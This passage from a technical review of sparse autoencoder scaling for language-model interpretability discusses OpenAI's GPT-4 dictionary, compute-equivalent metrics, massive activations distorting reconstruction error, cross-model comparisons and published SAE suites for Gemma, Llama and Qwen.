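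Wider dictionaries also need more training data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$. Compute per token grows with $n$, so total compute grows roughly as $n^{1.65}$. Going from 16.8 million latents to a billion would take about 850 times as much compute, and at $k = 128$ it would lower the error from 0.23 to 0.20. This estimate may be optimistic. Gao and colleagues point out that the token trend has to break at some point, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero.

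There is a problem with the floors, however. As compute goes to infinity, the compute formula approaches an error of 0.09, while the joint formula at $k = 128$ approaches 0.18. An SAE with a limited budget can't do better than one with unlimited data and compute, so for the same $k$ the compute formula's floor should be at least as high as the joint formula's, but it is much lower. The compute formula goes below 0.18 once the SAE has used about 0.5% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

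Gao and colleagues do not give the value of $k$ used for the compute curve, but no reasonable value would remove the conflict. The irreducible term in the joint formula drops to 0.09 only when $k$ is around 360,000, where the formula does not apply because reconstruction becomes trivial once $k$ approaches the dimension of the residual stream. So at least one of the floors must be a wrong prediction for very large SAEs. Gao and colleagues warn that some of their fits are noisy, particularly for GPT-4, because they tried only a coarse set of learning rates.

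### How far to trust the irreducible term

Gao and colleagues included a constant term for irreducible error in both formulas, at the suggestion of their colleague Alec Radford, because the formulas fit substantially better with it. They had not expected to need one. A language model's loss has a floor because no model can predict text perfectly, but a wide enough SAE can reconstruct any activation exactly, which suggests that its error should go to zero.

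They do not claim to fully understand it, but they suspect some of the activation has little or no structure. To see what such a component would look like, they trained SAEs with $k = 32$ on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions. The error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for activations of a similar dimension from GPT-2 small.

An error component that scales with an exponent of $-0.04$ shrinks by only about 9% when the dictionary is made ten times as wide. Over the widths that Gao and colleagues plotted, it would be very hard to tell apart from a constant. The irreducible term could therefore be error that no number of latents will remove, or error that falls so slowly that the fit treats it as fixed. The difference matters in theory, but halving such a slow component would take about 34 million times as many latents, which is impractical.

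Later fits do not settle which it is. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs on text embeddings, each a single vector representing the whole abstract of a scientific paper. It fits the error with a power law in the width, with no constant term, and calls the scaling precise. The exponents ranged from 0.12 to 0.18 and increased with $k$, which agrees with the GPT-4 result that width helps more when more latents are active. However, embeddings may be easier to describe than the residual stream of a language model.

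*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended the joint formula and refitted it to TopK SAEs with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents. If its last two coefficients have the same role as in OpenAI's formula, the floor at $k = 128$ is near 0.06, about a third of the value for GPT-4. But these widths span only a factor of four, which is a weak basis for extrapolating to infinite width.

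### The GPT-4 dictionary

Gao and colleagues trained the paper's largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its latents were dead, leaving about 15 million live ones, more than the 12 million in Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet.

OpenAI's researchers credit two changes to the training method with reducing the number of dead latents, which are latents that have stopped activating. They initialized each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder column. They also added a second term to the loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the rest of the SAE got wrong. Without this term, a dead latent normally gets no training signal.

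When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 98.2% of its loss advantage over zero ablation, but its loss was no better than that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Both figures describe the same added loss. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that 1.8% of it can still be a lot, and language models improve so slowly with compute that a small rise in loss can cancel the benefit of most of their training. Suppose, for example, that a tenfold cut in GPT-4's compute would raise its loss by 0.12 nats. If zeroing the residual stream raised the loss by 6.8 nats, then an SAE that added 0.12 nats would have a loss recovered of

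$$1 - \frac{0.12}{6.8} \approx 98.2\%$$

and a compute equivalent of 10%. The two losses are invented, since OpenAI did not publish the real ones, but they are not far-fetched. In Gemma-7B, zeroing the residual stream at a middle layer raised the loss by almost 28 nats.

An SAE with 16 million latents could do better than the 10% figure. Gao and colleagues ran out of compute before theirs converged, so they left it out of their series of converged SAEs. They do not report its $k$, and a larger $k$ would presumably have added less loss. However, the figure also counts what the SAE reconstructs using latents nobody can interpret. Gao and colleagues report that many of the activations they sampled at random, especially in GPT-4, did not yet match a single clear meaning. A person could therefore explain less of GPT-4 with this dictionary than the compute equivalent suggests.

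### Where the compute measure came from

Leo Gao had raised the idea a few weeks earlier in comments on the AI Alignment Forum, where Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced their paper on Gated SAEs in April 2024. Gao asked why they used zero ablation as the baseline, and said it had completely destroyed the model's loss in his own experiments. He reckoned that GPT-2 would probably "recover" 90% of GPT-4's loss by this standard, even though GPT-2 explains only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do. He suggested that the equivalent loss of compute efficiency might be a more natural measure.

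GPT-2 could score so well because zero ablation gives a much higher loss than even a weak model does. For example, if zero ablation gives a loss of 12 nats and a strong model has a loss of 2, a weak model with a loss of 3 recovers 90% of the difference.

Two researchers who co-wrote the Gated SAE paper replied, and neither strongly defended zero ablation. Neel Nanda called it "pretty sketchy" and preferred replacing activations with their mean. But he thought the choice made no difference to his paper, which compared two kinds of SAE at the same site in the same model. A different baseline would rescale both scores without changing their order. This is a fair defence of the Gated SAE results, but it doesn't apply to comparisons between subject models, because each model has its own baseline.

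Arthur Conmy explained that his team had used zero ablation mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and because it is a bit easier to explain. He had two objections to the compute measure. It takes a lot of work to calculate, since it requires knowing how smaller language models perform and can't be computed from the SAE alone. He also thought it would not transfer well between sites in a model, because splicing in an SAE for an attention layer degrades the model's performance far less than splicing one into the residual stream.

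Gao answered that smaller models take little compute compared with the big one, that many model families already include them, and that any reconstruction-based measure has trouble with different sites because different parts of a model carry different information. Conmy then withdrew his point about sites because one could always rescale the compute figure as well. He still expected the measure to be useful but compute-intensive, and to supplement loss recovered rather than replace it.

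Nanda thought the compute measure would be nice to have, but that getting the scaling laws precise enough would be a pain. Precision matters because the compute equivalent is very sensitive to the slope of the loss-versus-compute curve.

### Why the same added loss costs a better model more

Suppose that the loss of a family of models follows

$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-b},$$

where $E$ is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text. The rest, $R = a\,C^{-b}$, is the reducible loss of a model trained with compute $C$. An SAE adds $\Delta$ to the loss. A model with the same loss as the one running on reconstructions would have a smaller compute budget $C'$ that satisfies

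$$a\,C'^{-b} = R + \Delta.$$

Dividing by $R = a\,C^{-b}$ and solving for the ratio of the budgets gives

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{R}\right)^{-1/b}.$$

The compute equivalent therefore depends on the added loss as a fraction of the reducible loss. For example, if $b = 0.05$ and an SAE adds 0.1 nats (these numbers are also invented), the compute equivalent is $1.1^{-20}$, or about 15%, for a model with a reducible loss of 1.0. For a better model with a reducible loss of 0.5, it is $1.2^{-20}$, or about 2.6%.

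This happens because the loss curve flattens as models improve. In this example, a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by about 0.12 nats for the weaker model but only 0.06 nats for the better one. An SAE that adds the same number of nats to every model's loss is therefore equivalent to a larger proportional cut in compute on better models. To keep the compute equivalent constant, the SAE's added loss would have to shrink in proportion to the reducible loss.

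The effect builds up slowly, though, because with $b = 0.05$, halving the reducible loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute. If the better model had only a thousand times the compute of the weaker one, the compute equivalent would fall from 15% to about 7%. With a million times the compute, it falls to 2.6%, but the better model running on reconstructions still performs like a model trained with about 27,000 times the weaker model's compute.

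A falling compute equivalent therefore shows that SAEs are not improving as fast as the models, but doesn't on its own show that they are getting worse at reconstruction. Whether that is the right standard depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to explain what a new model can do that its predecessor couldn't will care about the last few hundredths of a nat, since that small difference in loss may reflect the new abilities.

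### Billions or trillions of features

OpenAI wrote in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), its announcement of the paper, that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take "billions or trillions of features", which would be challenging even with its improved methods.

OpenAI gave no calculation for this range, and the joint formula doesn't provide one. At $k = 128$, the formula gives an error of 0.20 for a billion latents and 0.18 for a trillion, so a thousand times more latents would hardly improve the reconstruction. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, but they suggest that OpenAI was thinking more about covering rare concepts than about reducing the average error. Judging by the formula, better ways to reduce the error would be to allow more active latents or to find a better method than the one behind the fit.

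### Later tests of the two results

Papers have cited OpenAI's 10% compute figure more often than they have repeated the measurement. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, treats the figure as a substantial concern about the accuracy of SAEs but does not measure it on another model.

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) used a similar measure to test written explanations of a transcoder's latents in a Pythia model. It replaced the latents with values that another language model had predicted from the explanations. With every latent replaced, the model did about as well as a version of Pythia saved after 10–15% of its training data. Setting the MLP layer's output to zero gave a similar loss, so the explanations contributed almost nothing, even though the percentage sounds close to OpenAI's.

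Conmy's original worry about different sites was therefore reasonable. Deleting a single MLP layer does so little damage that even a useless replacement can have a compute equivalent above 10%, whereas reaching 10% in the residual stream is a real achievement. The compute measure avoids the inflated scores that zero ablation gives in the residual stream, but at an MLP layer it too needs a baseline.

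*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) partly replicated OpenAI's result on subject-model size outside language. It trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on three DINOv3 image models, with 22, 86 and 303 million parameters. At a given L0, the larger models' activations were harder to reconstruct. However, the comparison uses raw squared error, which can differ between models simply because one has larger activations.

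The paper also lists normalised errors for a set of SAEs chosen for how well their latents matched known visual concepts. Most differ too much in L0 to compare, but two at the last layer are close. The SAE for the smallest model had an error of 0.29 with 95 active latents, and the one for the middle-sized model had an error of 0.36 with 90. This agrees with OpenAI's result, although it is only one pair.

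The three image models learned from the same larger model, and the paper conjectures that they therefore learned the same set of concepts. If that is right, a bigger model can be harder to reconstruct without containing more concepts, and having more features would not fully explain why GPT-4 is harder to reconstruct either. The SAEs on larger image models also recovered more of the known concepts, despite their higher error.

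*Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) found the opposite trend in existing SAEs for Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, with lower error for larger models. But the share of latents active at a time was more than 100 times as high in the Gemma SAE as in the Pythia one, and the paper attributes the trend to that. Because the comparison did not control for this difference, it provides little evidence about the effect of model size and shows how easily uncontrolled comparisons can reverse the trend.

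No published work appears to have repeated OpenAI's experiment on another family of language models, with the same $k$ and a range of dictionary widths for each model size. Delisle and Tan come closest. They use a single TopK recipe for ten open models, but their dictionaries are wider for models with wider residual streams, and they report the added loss in nats without converting it into compute.

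## One training recipe applied to open models of different sizes

Delisle and Tan trained the same kind of SAE on ten open models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. They give the dimension of every residual stream, which OpenAI did not do for its GPT-4 experiments, and they report added loss for most of the models. They wanted to explain why SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points often differ in which latents matter most, rather than to study model size. They traced these differences to a few extremely large activation values, which also distort the usual measure of reconstruction error.

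### The recipe

Delisle and Tan ran 5 million tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through each model in passages of at most 128 tokens and recorded the residual stream after the middle layer. Their standard SAE is a TopK SAE with four latents per dimension of the stream and 64 active latents per token. Training took 20,000 steps of 4,096 activations each, or about 82 million draws from a pool of 5 million, so each activation was used about 16 times. The widest dictionary has 32,768 latents, while OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million and was trained on 40 billion tokens.

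For Llama-3.1-70B, the paper reports only the share of latents that matched between two training runs, not FVU or added loss. The accuracy figures therefore cover nine models, the largest of which has 9 billion parameters.

### Massive activations

In many transformers, a few entries of the residual stream have extremely large values at a few tokens, often the first token of a passage. These massive activations depend little on the text. Early MLP layers produce them, and the tokens where they occur receive a large share of the attention in later layers.

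As a result, a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounts for between 69% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the nine models. Training creates this direction. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share of the variance rises from 10% after the first layer to more than 90% a few layers later, while in randomly initialised copies of the model it stays near 5% throughout.

The models' predictions depend heavily on the first principal component of their activations (PC1). When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value along PC1 with the average, the loss of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.58 to 8.44 nats. But PC1 is only one number per token, and SAEs reproduce it almost perfectly. If that number accounts for most of the variance, an SAE can score very well while reconstructing the rest of the activation badly.

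To measure the rest separately, split the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$ into a part $e_{\parallel}$ along PC1 and a part $e_{\perp}$ perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of $e$. The variance splits in the same way, into $V_{\parallel}$ and $V_{\perp}$, with total $V$. So

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|e_{\parallel}\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|e_{\perp}\|^2}{V} = \frac{V_{\parallel}}{V}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\|e_{\parallel}\|^2}{V_{\parallel}} + \frac{V_{\perp}}{V}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\|e_{\perp}\|^2}{V_{\perp}}.$$

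Writing $w$ for PC1's share of the variance, $V_{\parallel}/V$, this becomes

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}.$$

Delisle and Tan call the last factor content FVU. In their SAEs, the error along PC1 makes up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w}.$$

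Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case. PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance, which leaves 0.112% for all the other directions together. The SAE misses 33% of that remainder, and

$$0.00112 \times 0.33 \approx 0.00037,$$

so the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance. A reconstruction that copied PC1 and used the average for everything else would already explain 99.89%. Everything the SAE learned about the other 3,583 dimensions shows up as the last 0.07 percentage points.

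Total FVU for the same SAE can also change a great deal with passage length. Delisle and Tan tested a published SAE for Pythia-160M and found a total FVU of 0.024 on passages of 128 tokens and 0.119 on passages of 2,049 tokens. It was higher on the longer passages because first tokens were rarer and PC1 accounted for only 33% of the variance, compared with 88% on the shorter ones. Content FVU fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178.

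### Error in the Pythia series

Four of the nine models belong to the Pythia family. They come closest to a controlled comparison across sizes because they have similar designs and training data, although the smallest was trained on a version of the data with duplicates removed. The table gives their results on held-out WikiText.

| Model | Dimensions | Variance along PC1 | Total FVU | Content FVU | Added loss (nats) |
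|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 81.9% | 0.020 | 0.113 | 0.176 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 93.1% | 0.010 | 0.149 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 96.2% | 0.009 | 0.227 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 95.5% | 0.013 | 0.284 | 0.238 |

Total FVU shows no clear trend, but content FVU rises with each increase in model size and is 2.5 times as high in the largest model as in the smallest. Between 70M and 1.4B, total FVU falls by more than half even though the SAE reconstructs the variance outside PC1 less accurately, because that variance shrinks from 18% to 4% of the total. The rise in content FVU is far too large to be random variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.00015 for Pythia-1.4B.

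The added loss is harder to interpret. It falls over the first three models and then more than doubles, so Pythia-6.9B is the only evidence that it grows with size. Delisle and Tan measured it with one SAE per model, on about 17,600 predictions, and do not report how much it varies between training runs. The choice of layer can also affect the added loss more than model size does. In a separate experiment on Pythia-1.4B, SAEs at the last layer added 0.44 nats more than SAEs at the middle layer, over three times the range across models in the table.

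Still, the loss increase for Pythia-6.9B is large when converted into compute. The SAE raises the model's loss on this text from 2.967 nats to 3.205, slightly worse than the 3.190 of an unmodified Pythia-1.4B. The Pythia models all trained on about the same number of tokens, so the 1.4B model took about a fifth of the compute, and the 6.9B model with its SAE performs about as well as a model trained with a fifth of its compute. For Pythia-1.4B, interpolating between the losses of the 160M and 1.4B models gives a compute equivalent of roughly 70%. These are rough estimates from a handful of models, but they suggest that the compute equivalent drops a lot between the 1.4B and 6.9B models.

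### Removing PC1 before training

Massive activations might also cause the rising content error. In the three models where Delisle and Tan counted, about 63 of a standard SAE's 64 active latents point partly along PC1 on tokens with massive activations. Several such latents can add up to PC1 while their other components cancel, and TopK training doesn't penalise using several latents instead of one. This leaves hardly any latents to describe the rest of the activation.

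The correction, called bypass, removes the PC1 component from every activation, trains the SAE on what remains, and adds the original component back to the reconstruction. It lowered content FVU in all nine models, but by under 2% in the Pythia series. The corrected Pythia values are 0.112, 0.147, 0.223 and 0.278, which is almost the same rise as before. Massive activations therefore do not cause the rise in Pythia's content FVU, although they do hide the trend in its total FVU.

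In Qwen-2.5-7B, bypass reduced content FVU from 0.330 to 0.218 and the added loss from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. Bypass has a slight advantage because it carries the PC1 value in addition to its 64 latents, but an SAE with 63 latents and the PC1 value kept 99.4% of the improvement. Even on ordinary tokens, 27 of the 64 active latents in the standard Qwen SAE pointed partly along PC1, compared with about three in GPT-2 and one in Pythia-1.4B.

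### 64 latents for a longer vector

The rise in the Pythia series could come mainly from the recipe, which keeps $k$ fixed at 64. Pythia-70M therefore gets one active latent for every 8 dimensions of its residual stream, while Pythia-6.9B gets one for every 64.

Principal component analysis (PCA) provides a baseline for the SAE's error. It finds the fixed, mutually perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It doesn't learn a dictionary of concepts, so its error shows how much of the activations a simple 64-number summary would miss. Delisle and Tan computed the content FVU left by the 64 strongest directions after PC1, using activations from the training set. The last column of the table divides the SAE's error by PCA's.

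| Model | PCA with 64 directions | SAE with 64 active latents | SAE ÷ PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.336 | 0.116 | 0.35 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.439 | 0.151 | 0.34 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.660 | 0.229 | 0.35 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.745 | 0.282 | 0.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.523 | 0.207 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.522 | 0.210 | 0.40 |

The SAE's error is about 35% of PCA's in the three smaller Pythia models and 38% in the largest. In the two Gemma models, neither error changes much with size. So most of the rise in error in Pythia seems to occur because the activations' variance is spread more widely, which makes them harder for either method to summarise in 64 numbers. Compared with a more flexible version of PCA, which picks the best 64 directions for each token, the SAEs do better in the two larger Pythia models than in the two smaller ones.

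The rise is still real. A larger model may spread its variance more widely because it represents more concepts at once, in which case a fixed number of latents, here 64, explains less of it. But the comparison gives little reason to think that SAEs stop working as models grow.

Delisle and Tan varied $k$ and the width on GPT-2 but not on the larger models. The table gives the median content FVU over ten training runs.

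| SAE on GPT-2 | Content FVU |
|---|---|
| Standard (3,072 latents, $k = 64$) | 0.149 |
| Half the width | 0.176 |
| Double the width | 0.131 |
| $k = 32$ | 0.183 |
| $k = 128$ | 0.113 |

On GPT-2, going from 32 to 128 active latents reduced the error by 38%, or a little over a fifth per doubling. Raising $k$ from 64 to 512 would give Pythia-6.9B as many active latents per dimension as Pythia-70M. If the error fell at the same rate, Pythia-6.9B's content FVU would drop from 0.284 to about 0.14, closing most of the gap with Pythia-70M's 0.113. Nobody appears to have run this test, and a rate measured on GPT-2 may not apply to a model with more than five times as many dimensions.

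The recipe also gives larger models an advantage, because the dictionary widens with the residual stream. In GPT-2, each doubling of the dictionary's width removed about 14% of the error. At that rate, Pythia-6.9B would have a content FVU of about 0.44 with a dictionary of only 2,048 latents, the width used for Pythia-70M. The trend across the Pythia series could therefore be nearly flat or much steeper, depending on which quantities the experimenter holds fixed.

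The training setup may also have put the larger models at a disadvantage. An SAE with four latents per dimension has about $8d^2$ weights, which is 2 million for Pythia-70M and 134 million for Pythia-6.9B. Both SAEs trained on 5 million activations each, for the same number of steps. The larger SAE doesn't seem to have memorised its data, since its error was almost the same on training text (0.282) as on held-out text (0.284), but it may still have needed more steps or more varied text.

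The share of latents in regular use also falls, from 98% of the dictionary in Pythia-70M to 56% in Pythia-6.9B. This drop may overstate the loss of capacity, because Delisle and Tan count a latent as alive only if it activates on more than about one token in 1,065, a much stricter cutoff than the one in 10 million that Gao and colleagues use. In Pythia-6.9B, 64 of the 16,384 latents are active on each token, so the average latent activates on one token in 256, compared with one in 32 in Pythia-70M. Many useful but fairly rare latents in the larger model could therefore fall below the stricter cutoff.

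Using Wikipedia text probably makes all nine models look easier to reconstruct than general text would. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained on a single domain with those of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published suite for the Gemma 2 models. The specialised SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every sparsity level, on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Encyclopedia articles are also a fairly narrow domain. A large model can presumably do more than a small one with code, mathematics or long documents, and 128-token Wikipedia passages test little of that extra ability.

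### Models of similar size

Content error does not always rise with model size as steeply as it does in Pythia. From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, content FVU rises only from 0.208 to 0.217, and the added loss drops slightly. The residual stream widens by a factor of only 1.6, less than in either of the last two steps of the Pythia series. But at the rate seen between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, that widening would still raise content FVU by about 15%, compared with the actual increase of 4%.

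Four of the models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The table compares them with Gemma-2-2B, using standard SAEs and SAEs trained with bypass.

| Model | Content FVU, standard | Content FVU, bypass | Added loss, standard | Added loss, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.208 | 0.206 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.080 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.255 | 0.243 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
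| Pythia-6.9B | 0.284 | 0.278 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.330 | 0.218 | 0.115 | 0.065 |

Among the four larger models, the standard SAEs' content FVU ranges from 0.217 to 0.330. This spread of 0.113 is about two thirds of the spread across the whole Pythia series, whose largest model has roughly 100 times as many parameters as its smallest. Bypass halves the spread among the four models, mostly by lowering Qwen's FVU.

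Pythia-6.9B also has an unusually high added loss, at least twice that of any other model in the table. The other three models show nothing similar, which suggests that Pythia-6.9B isn't typical of its size. Its high added loss may have more to do with how Pythia was built or trained than with its 6.9 billion parameters.

### Massive activations in released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan also measured how much massive activations distort the total FVU of other groups' published SAEs. In Gemma Scope, Llama Scope (a suite for Llama-3.1-8B) and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, content FVU was typically only 2–5% higher than total FVU. The ratio of content to total FVU was 1.5 for the published Pythia SAE in its longest passages and about 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's later suite, tested on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The ratio can also vary within a suite. It was 1.56 for Gemma Scope's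 SAEs at a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B.

These ratios depend on which tokens are included and whether the activations are rescaled. The Gemma and Llama evaluations left out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, where massive activations often occur. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs rescale every token's activation vector to the same length. For the same GPT-2 dictionary, the ratio is 1.03 on rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones.

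Qwen-Scope, a suite of SAEs for Qwen models, has the largest ratios. Its developers removed activations of extreme length from the training data but did not publish the cutoff. Delisle and Tan therefore tested the SAEs for Qwen3-8B twice, first on all tokens and then without the roughly 0.8% of tokens whose activations were more than five times the median length. The table gives the results for SAEs with $k = 50$.

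| Layer | Total FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, filtered | Content FVU, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.02 | 178 | 0.240 | 0.247 |
| 18 | 0.225 | 20.8 | 0.329 | 0.337 |
| 30 | 0.074 | 0.295 | 0.284 | 0.308 |

Without the filter, content FVU is 175 times total FVU at layer 7, 92 times at layer 18 and 4 times at layer 30. With the filter, the ratios are between 1.02 and 1.09. An FVU of 178 means that the squared error is 178 times that of always guessing the mean. Qwen-Scope's SAEs were not trained on massive activations, and their errors on those few tokens are large enough to dominate the average over all tokens.

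At layers 18 and 30, total FVU looks better when the massive activations are included. At layer 30 it is 0.074 on all tokens and 0.284 after filtering, although the SAE and nearly all the text are the same. One suite can therefore score better than another because its evaluation includes more of the dominant direction, regardless of how well either reconstructs the rest.

Filtering the training data is a disadvantage if the SAE must later run inside the model on complete text, which includes massive activations. Delisle and Tan trained their own filtered SAEs on GPT-2. These were slightly more accurate than the standard ones on ordinary tokens, but on complete text, GPT-2's loss with reconstructions rose from 4.11 to 5.32 nats.

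### Other comparisons across sizes

The closest comparison from another group shows no rise in total error with model size. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE per model on the activations from all its layers, with 64 latents per dimension and $k = 32$. For five Pythia models from 70M to 1.4B, the FVU stayed between 0.081 and 0.106 and the added loss between 0.40 and 0.57 nats, with no steady trend in either. But this is total FVU, which is also roughly flat from Pythia-160M upwards in Delisle and Tan's results, so the content error could still be rising.

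Models from other families again differed more than the Pythia models did among themselves. Lawson and colleagues found an FVU of 0.210 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.299 for Llama-3.2-3B, but the added loss was only 0.35 nats for the Llama model, compared with 1.48 for the Gemma model.

Even for one small model, the absolute figures vary widely between studies. For Pythia-70M, Delisle and Tan report a total FVU of 0.020, and Lawson and colleagues report 0.097. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average explained variance of 75%, or an FVU of 0.25, for SAEs with the same relative width and $k$ as Lawson and colleagues' SAEs but trained separately for each layer. The highest figure is about 12 times the lowest, a much larger difference than any trend with model size in these studies.

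Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) cover the widest range of Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 latents per dimension and $k = 32$ on 100 million tokens, and trained matching SAEs on copies of each model with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained models'. For Pythia-70M, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* reports average explained variances of 75% for the trained model and 71% for a version with the trained token embeddings but random weights elsewhere.

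A model with random weights has learned nothing, so accurate reconstruction alone cannot show that an SAE has captured what a model learned in training. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself may have a sparse structure, which random layers largely preserve. They recommend random models as a routine baseline. In a comparison across sizes, this baseline could help separate the error due to a wider network from the error due to what the network has learned.

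## Published dictionary suites for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models

Training SAEs on modern language models is expensive, so several groups have released large suites of them for open models. The suites contain thousands of SAEs, on models with up to 35 billion parameters, but nobody designed them to test whether error grows with model size. The developers chose widths, sparsity levels and training text to suit their users and budgets, and these choices often change along with the subject model. If the SAE for one model has a higher error than the SAE for another, the cause may be the models or another difference between the SAEs.

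### The five suites

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes Google DeepMind's first suite, which covers the Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu et al., 2024) presents 256 dictionaries trained on a single model, Llama-3.1-8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) extends the Google suite to five Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind (2025) announced its release on 19 December.

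Alibaba's Qwen models have two suites. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers seven models. Two of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters on each token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* introduces the other suite, Qwen3-Instruct SAE, for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models.

| Suite | Subject models | SAE type | Latents | L0 | Training text |
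|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | JumpReLU | 16K to 1M | Several per site | 4–16 billion tokens, similar to Gemma 1's pretraining data |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | 32K, 128K | About 50 | SlimPajama, a public mixture of web text, code, books and papers |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | JumpReLU | 16K to 1M | Targets from 10 to 150 | Similar to Gemma 3's pretraining data |
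| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5: 1.7B to 35B | TopK | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 | Alibaba's in-house pretraining data |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3: 1.7B, 4B, 8B | JumpReLU | 16K, 65K (for 1.7B) | 80 or 160 | 90% of a 10-billion-token sample of educational web text |

Two of the suites cover their largest model less fully than the smaller ones. Gemma Scope has SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of the 2B and 9B models. For the 27B model, it has SAEs only for the residual stream, at three layers and in one width. Qwen3-Instruct SAE covers every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models but only layers 0 to 8 of the 8B model, which has 36 layers.

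The likely reason is the amount of storage and compute required. To train one SAE on 8 billion tokens, Lieberum and colleagues stored about 100 tebibytes of activations for a single site in Gemma 2 9B. The whole project filled about 20 pebibytes of disk and used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3.

### Gemma Scope across three model sizes

Lieberum and colleagues evaluated their SAEs on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens. They plot added loss and FVU against L0 but give no values in the text, and they don't discuss whether accuracy changes with the size of the subject model. They plot the curves for the 27B model separately from those for the other two models.

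The suite contains SAEs that match fairly well across the three sizes. The table lists the residual-stream SAEs with 131,072 latents that come exactly halfway through each model. Each SAE was trained on 8 billion tokens. Layer numbers start from 0, so layer 12 is the 13th of 26.

| Model | Layer | Dimensions | Latents per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 of 26 | 2,304 | 57 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 42 | 3,584 | 37 |
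| Gemma 2 27B | 22 of 46 | 4,608 | 28 |

These SAEs have the same width, depth, training method and amount of training text, but those for larger models have fewer latents per dimension. Gemma Scope also includes a 65,536-latent SAE for the 2B model, at the same layer and with the same amount of training text, which allows a closer comparison with the 27B model. The 27B model's residual stream has exactly twice as many dimensions as the 2B model's, so this SAE and the 131,072-latent SAE for the 27B model both have 28 latents per dimension.

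The choice between the 2B model's two dictionaries could reverse the apparent effect of model size. In Delisle and Tan's experiments on GPT-2, doubling the width removed about 14% of the content error, whereas their SAE for Gemma-2-9B had only about 4% more content error than their SAE for Gemma-2-2B. If the true effect of size in Gemma 2 is that small, the larger model could look harder to reconstruct when the number of latents is held fixed and easier when the number of latents per dimension is held fixed.

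Lieberum and colleagues set the sparsity indirectly, by varying the weight of the penalty, so the L0 values of the released SAEs may not match from one model to the next. A fair comparison would take each model's error at the same L0 from its curve of error against L0.

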